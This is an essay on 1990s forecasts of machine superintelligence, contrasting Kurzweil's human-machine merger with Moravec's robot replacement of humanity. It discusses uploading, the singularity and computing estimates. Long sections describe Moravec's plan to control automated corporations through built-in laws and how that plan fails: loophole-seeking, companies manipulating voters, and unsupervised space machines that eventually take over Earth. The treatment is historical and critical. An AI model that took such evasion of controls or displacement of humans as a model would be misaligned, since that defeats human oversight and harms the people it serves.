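# Merging with machines or being replaced by them: two endings in 1990s forecasts

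## The books and ideas behind the debate

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, a handful of scientists, inventors and science-fiction writers in the United States forecast that machines would overtake human intelligence within about fifty years. They largely agreed on why this would happen but disagreed about what would then happen to people. One ending was *merger*, in which living people turn by stages into partly or wholly machine-based beings. The other was *replacement*, in which separately built machines take over from humans, who decline, lose their influence or die out. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote the best-known account of merger, and the roboticist Hans Moravec the best-known account of replacement. Both extended their forecasts to about 2099.

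Computer Graphics World (2000) printed Kurzweil's forecast that in 2099 there would be no clear line between humans and computers. Most seemingly conscious beings would have no permanent body and would run on computing power spread across the Web. In *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think*, Kurzweil (2000) expected that nearly all humans by then would have some artificial intelligence of their own, and that nonbiological thinking would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than biological thinking. He still considered that thinking human in origin, so he was predicting that people would merge with machines, not be replaced by them.

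Moravec's 2099 has two populations. On Earth, humans live in comfortable retirement on pensions they vote themselves, funded by taxes on fully automated companies. Anyone who wants to grow far beyond human limits must give up legal status as a human, accept a severance payment and leave the planet. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, called these emigrants *Exes*, and used the same word for company divisions in space that become independent of their parent firms. Exes redesign themselves as they please and become far more intelligent than anything on Earth. An Ex that falls behind its neighbours will probably end up as raw material for one of them. The retired humans are rich and, for the time being, safe, but nothing important depends on them any more.

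The two forecasts overlap, since Moravec's has some people becoming machines. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) had described moving a mind into a computer as his own way out of "the annoying certainty" that machines would overtake people in every field. But in Kurzweil's forecast much-altered people carry history forward, while in Moravec's the machines that people built do so, with some former humans among them.

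### From *Mind Children* to *Wired*

Moravec's *Mind Children* came first, in October 1988. Moravec, born in 1948, had built robots since childhood and had helped design planetary rovers for NASA while working on a doctorate at Stanford, according to Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. By 1988 he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, and Kirkus Reviews (1988) called him a world-class roboticist. The book's title was his name for intelligent robots, which he regarded as humanity's offspring by culture instead of by genes. He forecast a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, a collection of passages from the book.

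The book grew out of a disagreement about hardware. As a student at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory in the 1970s, Moravec worked on a robot that could see. John McCarthy, the laboratory's founder, held that existing computers were powerful enough for full intelligence and lacked only the right programs. Moravec's work on the robot suggested otherwise. Each camera image held a million points, and the laboratory's computer needed hours to fully match the views from two eyes, while human vision does far more every tenth of a second. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalled concluding that humanlike machines needed about a million times more computing power. He published a first version of the argument in the science-fiction magazine *Analog* in 1978. The forecast has always rested on estimating what the brain does and when a computer will do as much.

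Vernor Vinge gave the debate its most lasting word, *singularity*, in March 1993. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and had published science fiction since the 1960s. He presented his paper at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and a magazine version followed that winter. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He hoped that *intelligence amplification*, his term for reaching superhuman intelligence by joining people to computers, might be easier than building separate minds.

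Two books then appeared almost together. The preface of Moravec's *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* is dated May 1998, and reviewers and catalogues date the book to either 1998 or 1999. In it, Moravec (1999) predicted that machines would reach human intelligence in 2040 and surpass people by 2050. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* came out on 1 January 1999. Kurzweil was a successful inventor whose work included a text-to-speech reading machine for the blind, an electronic keyboard and speech-recognition software. MIT Technology Review's *The Story of the 21st Century* (2000) described him as one of the most audacious futurists around and, in some people's opinion, one of the most accurate. The publisher of one of his later books also credits him with a National Medal of Technology. Newspapers passed his dates on to general readers. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human'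 machines* opened with his predictions of a translating telephone within ten years and neural implants for most people in the 2020s.

Moravec was more open than most forecasters about his failed predictions. In the 1998 preface he admitted that the household robots he had hoped for in 1988 had not arrived, because nobody bought the first commercial machines and the companies that made them failed. He guessed that his new timetable was "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

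The last of the founding texts was a hostile one by Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy had spent his career building technology, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of it. In October 1999 he spoke about the dangers of new technology at his induction into the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which later printed the talk in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000). *Wired* magazine ran a much longer version, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", as its cover story in April 2000. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, summed up its warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Also that April, Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec took part in a symposium at Stanford.

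### Implants, uploading and the self

A *neural implant* is an electronic device in the brain or nervous system that repairs or extends its abilities. Simple ones already existed in the 1990s. Cochlear implants let some deaf people hear, other implants counteracted the tremors of Parkinson's disease, and researchers at Emory University had placed an electrode in the brain of a paralysed stroke patient, who could then communicate through a computer. These implants restored or supplied abilities that patients lacked, but Kurzweil's forecast required devices that would give healthy people better memory and reasoning. He expected swarms of *nanobots*, robots the size of blood cells, to do this from inside the brain's capillaries, because they could reach billions of places in the brain, while a surgeon can reach only a few.

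*Uploading* means copying or transferring the workings of a brain to a computer, so that the person is said to live on there. Writers in the 1990s also called it downloading. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) distinguished replacing the brain part by part over time from scanning it and loading the result into a computer.

Whether the person lives on depends on *pattern identity*, the view that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever that pattern continues. The best-known illustration is in Moravec (1989), *After Life*. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that behaves exactly as the layer does. The patient presses a button that puts the program in control, feels no change, and agrees to make the switch permanent. The surgeon removes the idle cells and moves down to the next layer. At the end the skull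 is empty and the patient, whose thinking was never interrupted, is running on the computer beside the table. Moravec took this to show that the person had survived, and added in support that living bodies constantly replace their material anyway. *Pattern Identity*, a critical reading of *Mind Children*, contrasts this view with what Moravec called body identity, the idea that a person is the particular stuff of the body. It objects that one can find weak points in Moravec's case without believing in body identity.

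The example is persuasive in large part because the process is gradual. Kurzweil considered a different kind of uploading, in which a scanner copies him while he sleeps and leaves the original unharmed. He granted that if someone then woke him and said his mind was saved and his old body was no longer needed, he would probably decide the copy was not him, "because I'm still here". This was a large concession, since he was otherwise sympathetic to pattern identity. The doctrine matters to a forecast because, if it is false, an upload is a new machine with a dead person's memories, and in a world full of uploads, machines have replaced people one at a time.

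The *singularity*, in Vinge's sense, is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes earlier rules useless for predicting the future. He reasoned that a being that thinks better than people will design better machines in less time, including still more intelligent ones. The statistician I. J. Good had described this runaway process in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" before that, though Vinge thought he meant ordinary technical progress growing too fast to follow. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of inventions. His definition fits both endings because it does not specify whether any of the superhuman minds used to be people.

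### What both camps took for granted

Both sides relied on steady growth in computing power, but they estimated in different ways how much would be needed to match the brain. Moravec started from the retina, which sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second. A computer-vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce the equivalent of each signal, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. Kurzweil counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 20 million billion calculations a second.

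Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 2,000 times larger than Moravec's, but the difference hardly affected either forecast. Computers gain a factor of 2,000 in eleven doublings, which take about 22 years at the rate Moravec measured, a thousandfold improvement every twenty years, and 11 years at the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported for the late 1990s. Despite his larger estimate, Kurzweil expected in *The Web Within Us* (1999) that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by 2019, while Moravec in 1998 allowed another forty years for a machine at that price. An error in estimating the brain's power would therefore only delay the result, but Vinge described how growth in computing power might end, which would prevent it. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than the usual estimates allow, which could mean that the machines of 1992 were as much as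 ten billion times too weak. In that case, Vinge thought, engineers might never automate the design of better hardware, and growth would level off in the early 2000s.

Moravec and Kurzweil both believed that machines would need more than raw computing power, and each man's plan for developing the software fits the ending he forecast. Moravec wanted to build robots that repeat the evolution of animal minds, from reptile-like to mammal-like to human, with each generation taking about a decade. This would produce a separate line of beings that develops alongside humanity. Kurzweil wanted to scan the human brain and copy its design, and he expected the resulting machines to claim to be human because of that origin. A reader who accepts Kurzweil's route will find it natural to call the outcome a merger, even before anyone has an implant.

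The second common assumption was that minds can run on machines. Vinge reported general agreement on this at a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. This is weak evidence, as he partly admitted, because the workshop was titled "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks". The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had both published arguments against machine minds, and Vinge accepted that if either was right, the singularity might never come. Merger depends on this assumption more than replacement does. Robots could take over every job and company by acting intelligently, whether or not they feel anything, but merger is worth wanting only if the machine has experiences and those experiences belong to the person who merged with it.

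Finally, both camps believed that nobody could stop the process. Vinge gave the clearest reason, arguing that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Moravec pointed to market forces, as The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) reported, and Kurzweil told his readers that there was "no turning back". The argument from competition is serious, but it shows only that stopping would be hard to coordinate, not that it would be impossible. Vinge himself left some room for choice. He compared the process to an avalanche that people could not prevent, but that they would set off themselves and might be able to steer.

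### Where they parted

If people could steer the change but not prevent it, it made sense to ask which ending they should steer towards. Part of the answer depends on whether people could keep pace with machines. Moravec noted that neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, while the computers of 1989 already switched billions of times. An implant adds fast components to a slow brain. If the brain limits the speed of the combined system, people who merge will either fall behind fully artificial machines or have to give up the brain. Chalmers expected that matching nonbiological systems would probably mean dispensing with the biological core entirely.

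People who could keep pace with the machines would still need a reason to care which ending happens. Moravec thought of intelligent robots as children, whose success a good parent welcomes. Someone who shares that attitude may see little to regret in replacement, provided humans have a comfortable retirement. Replacement is a much greater loss for people who want to live to see that future themselves, or who doubt that the machines would feel anything.

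"Merging" with machines may be a euphemism for being replaced by them. Kurzweil asked how a human brain enhanced a trillionfold by implants would differ from a computer that began as a brain scan and then grew a trillionfold. He meant that the two would be equivalent, and that humanity would therefore merge with its technology. But if they are equivalent, the biological person contributes about a trillionth of the result.

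## Replacement: Moravec's future in which robots take over from humans

Moravec published "The Age of Robots" in June 1993 and reused much of its text, under the same title, as chapter 5 of *Robot*. He set dates for four generations of robots that would retrace animal evolution: reptile-like machines that follow fixed programs (2000–2010), mammal-like ones that learn from their mistakes (2010–2020), primate-like ones that rehearse their actions in an internal simulation of the world (2020–2030), and machines that reason as people do (2030–2040). Moravec (1994) retold the scenario in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, raising his estimate of the computing power the last generation would need from 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second) to 30 million but keeping the date at 2040.

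### Income without work

Moravec thought that by around 2040 robots would be able to do every job at least as well as people. For some time before that, most people could still earn a living by serving and entertaining one another while robots grew the food and made the goods. But he argued that a service economy depends on farm and factory workers spending part of their wages on services, which gives service workers the money to buy food and goods. Robots don't buy services, so once they hold all the jobs in farming and manufacturing, money flows into those industries and stops coming back. In the extreme case, warehouses fill with goods that nobody can pay for.

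Shareholders would still receive dividends, so a small class of owners could employ everyone else as servants and entertainers, much as landowners once did. Moravec doubted that a majority with votes and free time would accept this. He mentioned a proposal by James Albus, head of the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries. His own plan for the United States relied on Social Security, the state pension system. The government would top up pensions from taxes on robot companies and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. He told Blair that this went against his "free-market reflexes" but that he saw no alternative to redistribution.

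By the time of *Robot*, Moravec no longer expected the owners to last either. Dewdney (1999) reported in *We, robots?* that Moravec now thought companies that spent resources on paying their owners would lose out to companies that did not, and that capitalism would end within a century. Dividends would then disappear along with wages, and people's only remaining claim on what the robots produce would be through taxation.

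Moravec pictured the workforce as a triangle, with robots entering at the broad, low-paid base and pushing people upwards until they left through the top. Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, agreed that most workers would become unemployable within Moravec's forty years, but thought automation was happening in a different order. Computers and machine tools were taking over the work of middle managers and skilled production workers. The jobs left to people were either too complex for a machine or too badly paid to be worth building one for.

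To show that people could live well without working, Moravec pointed to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money pays foreign workers to do much of the labour and most citizens seem content. He also argued that human instincts suit such a life, since hunter-gatherers in a good location could collect several days' food in an afternoon. These examples make it plausible that idle people can be happy, which many of his critics doubted, but they are weaker evidence that idle people can stay in charge. Citizens of the Gulf states are as intelligent as the workers they employ, and they control the police and the borders, whereas Moravec's retired humans would depend on robots that far exceeded them in every ability.

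### How voters would keep control

In Moravec's forecast, robots would have no vote. He called the vote one of the few advantages humans would retain, and thought voters' main job in the twenty-first century would be to protect their pensions. Voters could tax, fine or dissolve companies, and could hire other companies to use force against any that resisted. Most importantly, they could decide what goals the companies pursued.

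This last form of control depends on how a fully automated company would think. Moravec imagined a powerful planning system that predicts the results of possible actions, and a much simpler set of modules that rates each result as good or bad and so gives the company its character. Voters would require every company's rating modules to include the whole body of corporate law, including human rights and limits on monopoly. A company built this way would have no wish to cheat, but it might still find what Moravec called "creative interpretations" of the law, so he allowed for a period of adjustment. He added "police" clauses, which would make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue, and antitrust clauses, which would limit collusion and split up any company that grew too large.

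Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior minds in what he called bondage. He argued that enslaving humans takes constant force because they have inherited other desires, but an engineer can build a robot that enjoys serving. But in a 1986 magazine review, he had asked why machines millions of times more intelligent than humans should exist only to keep humans in luxury. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on artificial intelligence, quoted the question in February 1999 during an email exchange with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had cited *Robot* to show that Moravec wanted the law to make robots "nice". In *Re*, Yudkowsky (1999) replied that Moravec had probably never considered that machines would form their own goals, and so would have taken no precautions against it.

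In a brief reply, Yudkowsky identified the weak point. Rating modules control a company's goals only if nothing else in the company produces goals. Moravec foresaw the occasional rogue, created by accident, by an unexpected interaction between parts or by a malicious person, and his police clauses would have the many loyal companies act against it. The clauses would not help if all the companies shared a design flaw, because the companies doing the policing would have it too.

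Moravec described another difficulty without treating it as one. To win customers, companies would build ever more detailed models of human psychology and use them to steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He discussed this as part of consumer life, but the same people are also the voters who write the tax laws. A company that can guide what people buy could presumably guide how they vote. Voters could outlaw political manipulation, but only if they noticed it.

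In *Superhumanism*, an interview that *Wired* published in October 1995, the science-fiction writer Charles Platt questioned Moravec about the same arrangement. He asked whether competing robot companies would look for loopholes and cheat on their taxes, as human businesses do. Moravec pointed to the police and antitrust clauses. Platt objected that these were a second set of rules to repair failures of the first, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the laws inside them, and he expected the best minds of the century to go into that work. The comfortable retirement was therefore a proposal that Moravec thought could fail, rather than a prediction of what would happen by itself.

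### Why the retirement would end

Even if the laws worked, Moravec did not think the arrangement would be permanent. His reason comes from a comparison in *Robot* that became much better known when *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reprinted it. Ten million years ago, sea separated North and South America, and the south had its own marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals came south with slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and ways of reproducing, and within a few thousand years they eliminated almost all the marsupials.

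Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, superior robots would drive humans to extinction. Robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to eat. This could happen without the robots being hostile or even noticing. Humans have "breathing room" because no market is completely free. Governments collect taxes, and taxes on robot labour could keep people in high style, "perhaps for a long while".

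The marsupials had no government and had not built their competitors, so their fate shows what happens where nobody interferes with competition, not what must happen to people. Moravec thought space would soon be a place without such interference. High taxes on large or dangerous plants would push companies to move their research there, where sunlight and raw materials are plentiful and risky experiments endanger no one. A small "seed" landed on an asteroid could use local material to grow into a facility of almost any size. As long as the parent company on Earth survived, its space division would still have to answer to customers and tax collectors. When a parent company failed, its research division would be left without an owner or supervision, and Moravec told Platt that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

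The orphaned division would still have its built-in laws, but they would have less and less effect because the machines would rarely meet the situations the laws were written for and would keep redesigning themselves with no voters to direct the changes. The free market of the marsupial comparison would therefore exist after all, in space near Earth.

Moravec suggested that the police clauses might expand into a planetary defence. But he expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's "tame" economy because it had fewer restrictions and more competition. The companies defending Earth would be slowed by rules that their opponents didn't have, and would fall further behind every year. Moravec seems to have accepted this consequence. In *Re*, a message in an email discussion called "Disquieting transhumanism", Fehlinger (2001) quotes a later page of *Robot*, where Moravec wrote that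 "The genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever" and that sooner or later something from the growing ecology in space would come back to bite.

Moravec described to Platt how this might happen. The machines in space would use up the material around them and compete mainly by thinking better than their neighbours. Wars would be rare, since fighting wastes energy and a third party can take what is left of both sides. As they competed, the machines would turn more and more matter into computing machinery, until a sphere of dense computation, surrounded by a shell of robots, was expanding towards Earth. Its inhabitants would eventually want the planet to use themselves. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless", because the machines would be so far ahead that people would not understand what had happened to them.

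Quick extinction is plausible if the gap in ability is as wide as Moravec supposed, but painless extinction is harder to accept. It would be painless if it came before anyone noticed, but in the marsupial comparison people slowly lose the ability to pay for food, which would be painful. Moravec's scenario includes both ways of dying out, and taxes protect people only from the slow one. He told Platt the odds that his projection was right were at least 50 percent.

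### Whether the successors are humanity's children

In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec admitted that robots could "displace us from existence" rather quickly. He was less alarmed than others because he saw the robots as mind children, "ourselves in more potent form". He thought people should give them every advantage and bow out when no longer able to contribute.

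The argument rests on a view of what makes humans human. In a passage of *Mind Children* reproduced on organism.earth, Moravec observed that people already depend on a vast and growing store of cultural information as well as on their genes. Intelligent robots could carry that culture forward without the genes, leaving human DNA "out of a job". Easton (1999), in *The Reference Library*, a sympathetic review in the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, drew the implication that if the mind is the most distinctively human thing about us, the children of our minds are our children in a more important sense than the children of our bodies.

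When Platt said that the machines would eventually break loose and bring about humanity's demise, Moravec rejected the word "demise". He said the robots would continue humanity, and would no more make it extinct than children make their parents' generation extinct. But parents die of age, whether or not they have children. Humans who built no superior robots could go on having ordinary children, generation after generation, and in Moravec's future that line stops. Moravec told Platt that it will stop anyway, because sooner or later there will be an ice age, an incurable disease, an unstable sun or a large meteor that people cannot deal with. This is a good reason to want descendants of some kind living away from Earth, but it does not explain why they should also take over Earth, or do so within a few generations when the sun has billions of years left.

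Moravec expected his robot heirs to keep many human values because the machines of the far future would develop from programs that people wrote, much as children take after their parents. "The Age of Robots" argues in more detail that no mind can foresee all the effects of redesigning itself, so a prudent one would change only the details and leave its basic principles alone. Each Ex might therefore have a rarely altered "constitution", which for former companies would probably retain much of corporate law. Exes would also benefit from behaving decently. A person can keep track of about two hundred others, but a superintelligent being could remember the conduct of billions, so a cheat would soon run out of partners.

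The argument from reputation is reasonable for dealings among Exes, who would have a motive to treat one another fairly because each has something the others want. But humans would have almost nothing to trade. Moravec expected Exes to routinely eat people who left Earth too late, so he evidently did not think this would ruin an Ex's reputation.

His case for lasting constitutions is weaker still, because he said that they would evolve. Accidents and occasional deliberate changes would produce variations, some would spread and others would die out, and those that remained would be the ones that helped their owners survive. In another essay, quoted by the economist Robin Hanson (2000) in *Re*, Moravec wrote that for anyone who hopes to live for a very long time, "survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing". If that is true of immortal individuals, it is also true of the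 values people put into their machines. By the end of *Robot*, the descendants have little in common with the humans they came from. Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, quoted Moravec's forecast of superminds whose affairs are to human concerns as ours are to those of bacteria. It is difficult to see how such beings could share human goals in any sense that would comfort a human.

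Another problem for the idea of inheritance is that, in Moravec's synopsis, the machines whose characters people would shape most carefully do not inherit the future. He distinguished "tame" superintelligences, which people design to look after humans, from "wild" ones beyond human constraints, and said that the future belongs to the wild ones.

Moravec also offered the hope that people might come back. The machines would take an interest in their origins, as biologists do in the origin of life, and would have enough computing power to reconstruct human society down to the atom by tracing events backwards. This would take very little of their resources, since he estimated that the matter in a single human body could, at the physical limit, store the living worlds of a thousand galaxies. He told Platt that the robots were much more likely to resurrect people than people's biological children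 were, and that they would do it so many times that anyone alive today is probably in one of their simulations.

In *Emptying the Trash*, a review in the *New York Press*, Christine Walker (1999) asked why the machines would bother to bring humans back, though she did not dispute the resources it would take. She pointed out that she was descended from something like an amoeba, but had not consulted one while writing her article and felt no urge to replay the contents of one. She thought superior minds would be more likely to delete their records of humanity, as a home computer empties its trash. Moravec's comparison with biologists is a fair response, since people do study amoebas. But a biologist who wants to understand where life came from does not need to bring back every early cell and let it live out its life. Curiosity about the past would give the machines a reason to keep good records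 and perhaps run a few reconstructions, but not to restore everybody. The hope of being restored also depends on pattern identity, the idea that a person survives if their pattern is preserved.

Platt also asked about people who want none of this. "They'll get used to it," Moravec said, and then argued, more persuasively, that nobody would impose the robots on anyone. People would choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, then to one that seems conscious and has their interests at heart, and he thought they would say yes each time. He may well be right, but nobody in this scenario gets to choose between having robots and having a human future. Each buyer decides about a single machine, and the takeover results from all the purchases together.

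Moravec did not think that people could choose at that level. He told Platt that thinkers like himself were mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. Joy disagreed when the online magazine *Salon* asked him about Moravec's evolutionary views in April 2000. He said that Americans had designed their constitution and economic system, and could choose what was in their interest whether or not it served "someone's notion of profit or destiny". T0Morrow (2000) passed on this reply in a message, *Bill Joy interviewed in Salon*, and complained that Joy misunderstood how unplanned systems such as markets work. Moravec's own proposals partly support Joy. The pension, the built-in laws and the ban on robot voters are all political decisions that override the market, and Moravec expected them to work for decades. Anyone who believes voters can do this needs a specific reason to think they could not also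 keep self-sufficient machines out of space.

### Becoming a machine as a way out

Moravec told Platt that people could survive the great catastrophes "by changing ourselves in the most fundamental way". This is an argument for merger, which his future allows under strict conditions.

He thought that a human who had become an expandable robot would be more dangerous than a company, because no built-in law would bind a former human. If governments did nothing, people of unlimited power might trample the planet on purpose or by accident. If governments banned conversion outright, some people would do it secretly, and he feared very ugly confrontations when the authorities found them. His compromise was to let people on Earth improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broadly human limits, and to make anyone who wanted more leave. The terms were as follows:

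| What the person gives up | What the person receives |
|---|---|
| Legal standing as a human being | Complete freedom from human law |
| Protection by the corporate police | No interference from Earth, and no help |
| The subsidised income | A severance payment large enough for a comfortable home in space |
| The vote | |
| The right to live on Earth | |

The companies would be responsible for enforcement. Their built-in laws would limit the powers they could sell to people, so nobody on Earth could simply buy a conversion. Moravec also thought that voters might allow a hedge, in which one copy of a person emigrates and another stays behind, "psychologically modified to prefer staying". This gives someone who accepts pattern identity a way to have both lives, but it is an odd safeguard for anyone else, since one copy goes into danger and the other has to be altered to be content.

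Dewdney noticed that the regulations in *Robot* are all meant to move superintelligence off the planet. As a result, two different groups end up in space. Ex-humans go by choice, and no compulsory law has ever applied to them. Ex-companies are there because their parent firms failed, and they bring a body of law that gradually stops mattering. The ex-humans are therefore less restrained at first. Moravec relied on their character, and asked why anyone would choose to become a psychopath.

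The difference would not last, because Exes of both kinds would trade inventions, skills and even entire personalities. After enough exchanges, it would be hard to tell which had once been a person and which a mining division. Moravec told Blair that in the computing sphere that came later, it would be difficult even to say where an individual ended and a community began. From the start, readers had trouble keeping the two groups apart. In his review, Easton used "Exes" only for transferred human minds, while Dewdney applied it to both uploaded people and artificial intelligences. Moravec had written in 1993 that whether humanity would have produced a successor or transformed itself depended on one's point of view.

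An individual emigrant's prospects are poor. The Exes already in space would have grown for years before a latecomer arrived, and Moravec compared the newcomers to hatchling turtles scrambling down a beach to the sea while birds swoop on them. Some might negotiate good terms in advance for being absorbed. According to the passages that Fehlinger copied out, others might spend their severance pay on a fast starship and escape because they were too small to be worth chasing. Even they would probably be caught eventually. In the draft chapter printed with Blair's interview, the sphere of computation expands as fast as any warning could travel and swallows early Exes in their outbound ships. These Exes carry on as simulations without knowing it. The machines that replaced humans might do much the same to those retired on Earth.

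Anyone who means to convert would therefore do better to convert early, before the competition grows. But the pension makes waiting comfortable, and those who live on it longest would have the worst chances when they left.

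## Merger: Kurzweil's future in which humans become machines

In Moravec's future, anyone who wants to become a machine has to leave the planet, but Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, expected people to change gradually on Earth until nearly everyone had become a machine by 2099. The book has a chapter each for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, written in the present tense as though from that year. Each ends with a conversation between the author, who remains in 1999, and Molly, an invented character who lives through the whole century. The main text of each chapter gives the figures, and Molly describes what it is like to go through the change.

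### The forecasts for four dates

Kurzweil tracked the growth of computing by how much computing power $1,000 (in 1999 dollars) would buy, and compared that amount with his estimate of the computing power of one human brain. He also estimated what share computers would hold of the world's computing capacity, counting both brains and computers.

| Year | Computing power for $1,000 | Computers' share of total capacity | Devices in and on the body |
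|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A trillion calculations a second, or 1/20,000 of a brain | No figure | People carry or wear at least a dozen computers |
| 2019 | About one brain | More than 10 percent | Hearing implants are in wide use; a few blind people have implants for sight |
| 2029 | 1,000 brains | More than 99 percent | Direct connections to the brain work well; implants for memory and reasoning are becoming available |
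| 2099 | No figure; all computing together reaches 10⁵⁵ calculations a second | No figure, but nearly all | Almost everyone who still has a biological brain also has implants |

The book gives two prices for a machine that matches the brain in 2019. The price is $1,000 in the table of contents and closing time line, but $4,000 in the chapter itself. The higher price fits Kurzweil's other figures better. With it, computing power per dollar grows about 5,000-fold in the decade before 2019 and 4,000-fold in the decade after. With the lower price, it grows 20,000-fold and then only 1,000-fold, a sharp slowdown in growth he believed was speeding up. At one doubling a year, the discrepancy equals about two years of growth, so it makes little difference to the overall forecast.

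In Kurzweil's 2019, computers match the brain's raw computing power, but none has passed a proper Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a computer by text and tries to tell which is which. Computers take part in most decisions, though the law still requires a human to be responsible for each one. By 2029 they pass the test routinely, and many of the leading artists are machines. Almost none of the world's roughly 12 billion people work in farming, manufacturing or transport, and most communication does not involve a human. Machines say they are conscious, and most people believe them.

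The direct brain connections that the book forecasts for 2029 let a computer, inside or outside the skull, do the work of part of the brain, such as the regions that recognise images or store long-term memories. These connections run through fairly conventional implants. A year later, in *Merging Human and Machine*, Kurzweil (2000) kept the date but predicted that nanobots would make the connections.

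### How Molly became a machine

In 2009 Molly is engaged to a man named Ben. In 2019 she has two children and a software assistant called George. She has just judged a Turing test but would not want to put George through one, because she half suspects that he has feelings. By 2029 she and Ben have separated, and George has become her partner. Implants in her spine let her touch him in virtual reality.

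At that point Molly still has a biological brain, and it holds her back. She has spent three years studying to sit in on a commission that is deciding whom the next census should count as a person. Her implants feed her prepared material, and she says she could not have managed without them, but the work is as tedious as college was. George downloads whatever he wants to know. He has invented a method for detecting diseased cells, but Molly holds the patent because the law does not recognise him.

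When Molly next appears, in 2099, she and George have merged. Scanners copied her brain in portions, and computers replaced the portions one by one over about a decade. She remembers her life before, during and after the change, and takes this as proof that she is still Molly, though Kurzweil presses her on whether she might be a copy. She no longer runs on any particular hardware, and she projects a body when she needs one. While talking to Kurzweil, she is also composing a symphony, sharing a virtual hamburger with George, trying to meditate and having one or two dreams. The symphony uses frequencies that an unenhanced person cannot hear. When asked whether she is a machine, she replies that this is no more for her to say than whether she is brilliant.

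Some details of Kurzweil's future are disturbing. Molly has a recurring dream in which she walks through millions of empty buildings. It ends in dread, but the feeling then disappears and she can't think about the dream any more. Kurzweil guesses that an antidepressant program is responsible. Regulations also require everyone to keep at least three backup copies of their mind, none more than ten minutes old, and the authorities hold one of them. A protest movement wants the right to destroy all of one's own copies. Molly is richer and far more capable than any biological person, but she has lost much of her control over her moods, the copies of her mind and whether to end her life. These losses come from existing as software, and would remain even if the machines treated people well.

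### Why Kurzweil thought merger was nearly inevitable

The forecast rests on what Kurzweil called the *law of accelerating returns*. An evolutionary process keeps a record of what has worked, as living things do in their DNA, and each new step builds on that record. The process therefore gets better at improving things, and the time between important steps gets shorter. In his formal statement, time speeds up exponentially as "order" increases exponentially, where order means information that fits a purpose. He regarded technology as a continuation of evolution, with written designs in place of genes, so he expected it to accelerate in the same way, with machines eventually designing their own successors.

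Kurzweil's main evidence was a graph of 49 notable computers built between 1900 and 1998, showing how many calculations a second each one delivered for $1,000. Steady exponential growth would have appeared as a straight line, but the line bent slightly upwards because growth was speeding up. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years at the start of the century and every year by its end. The trend had continued through five kinds of hardware: mechanical devices, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. *Moore's Law*, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, described only the last of these. Kurzweil expected it to fail by 2020, when parts of a transistor would be a few atoms thick, and thought that another technology, such as three-dimensional chips, would take over.

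Kurzweil knew the standard objection that exponential growth usually runs into a limit. Rabbits released in Australia, for example, multiply until they run short of food or meet a predator. He replied that technology needs only two resources, its own accumulated order and the surrounding disorder that supplies new options, and that neither can run out. This is unconvincing because chip factories also need energy, raw materials and paying customers. The historical record is a better argument. Growth had survived four changes of hardware, which makes a fifth plausible but is not enough to establish a law.

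In the epilogue, Kurzweil applied the law to any species that invents computers. The species improves slowly and its computers much faster, so they soon overtake it. He called the next step, merger, also inevitable. The species copies the design of its own brain into its computers and puts computers into its bodies and brains. It transfers the work of the brain and nervous system to the new technology region by region, until the machines "ultimately replace" the biological organs. He thought practical and ethical objections could delay this but not prevent it, and that the same must happen on every planet where a technological species survives. Any visitors from other stars would therefore probably be merged beings too, in spacecraft smaller than a grain of sand.

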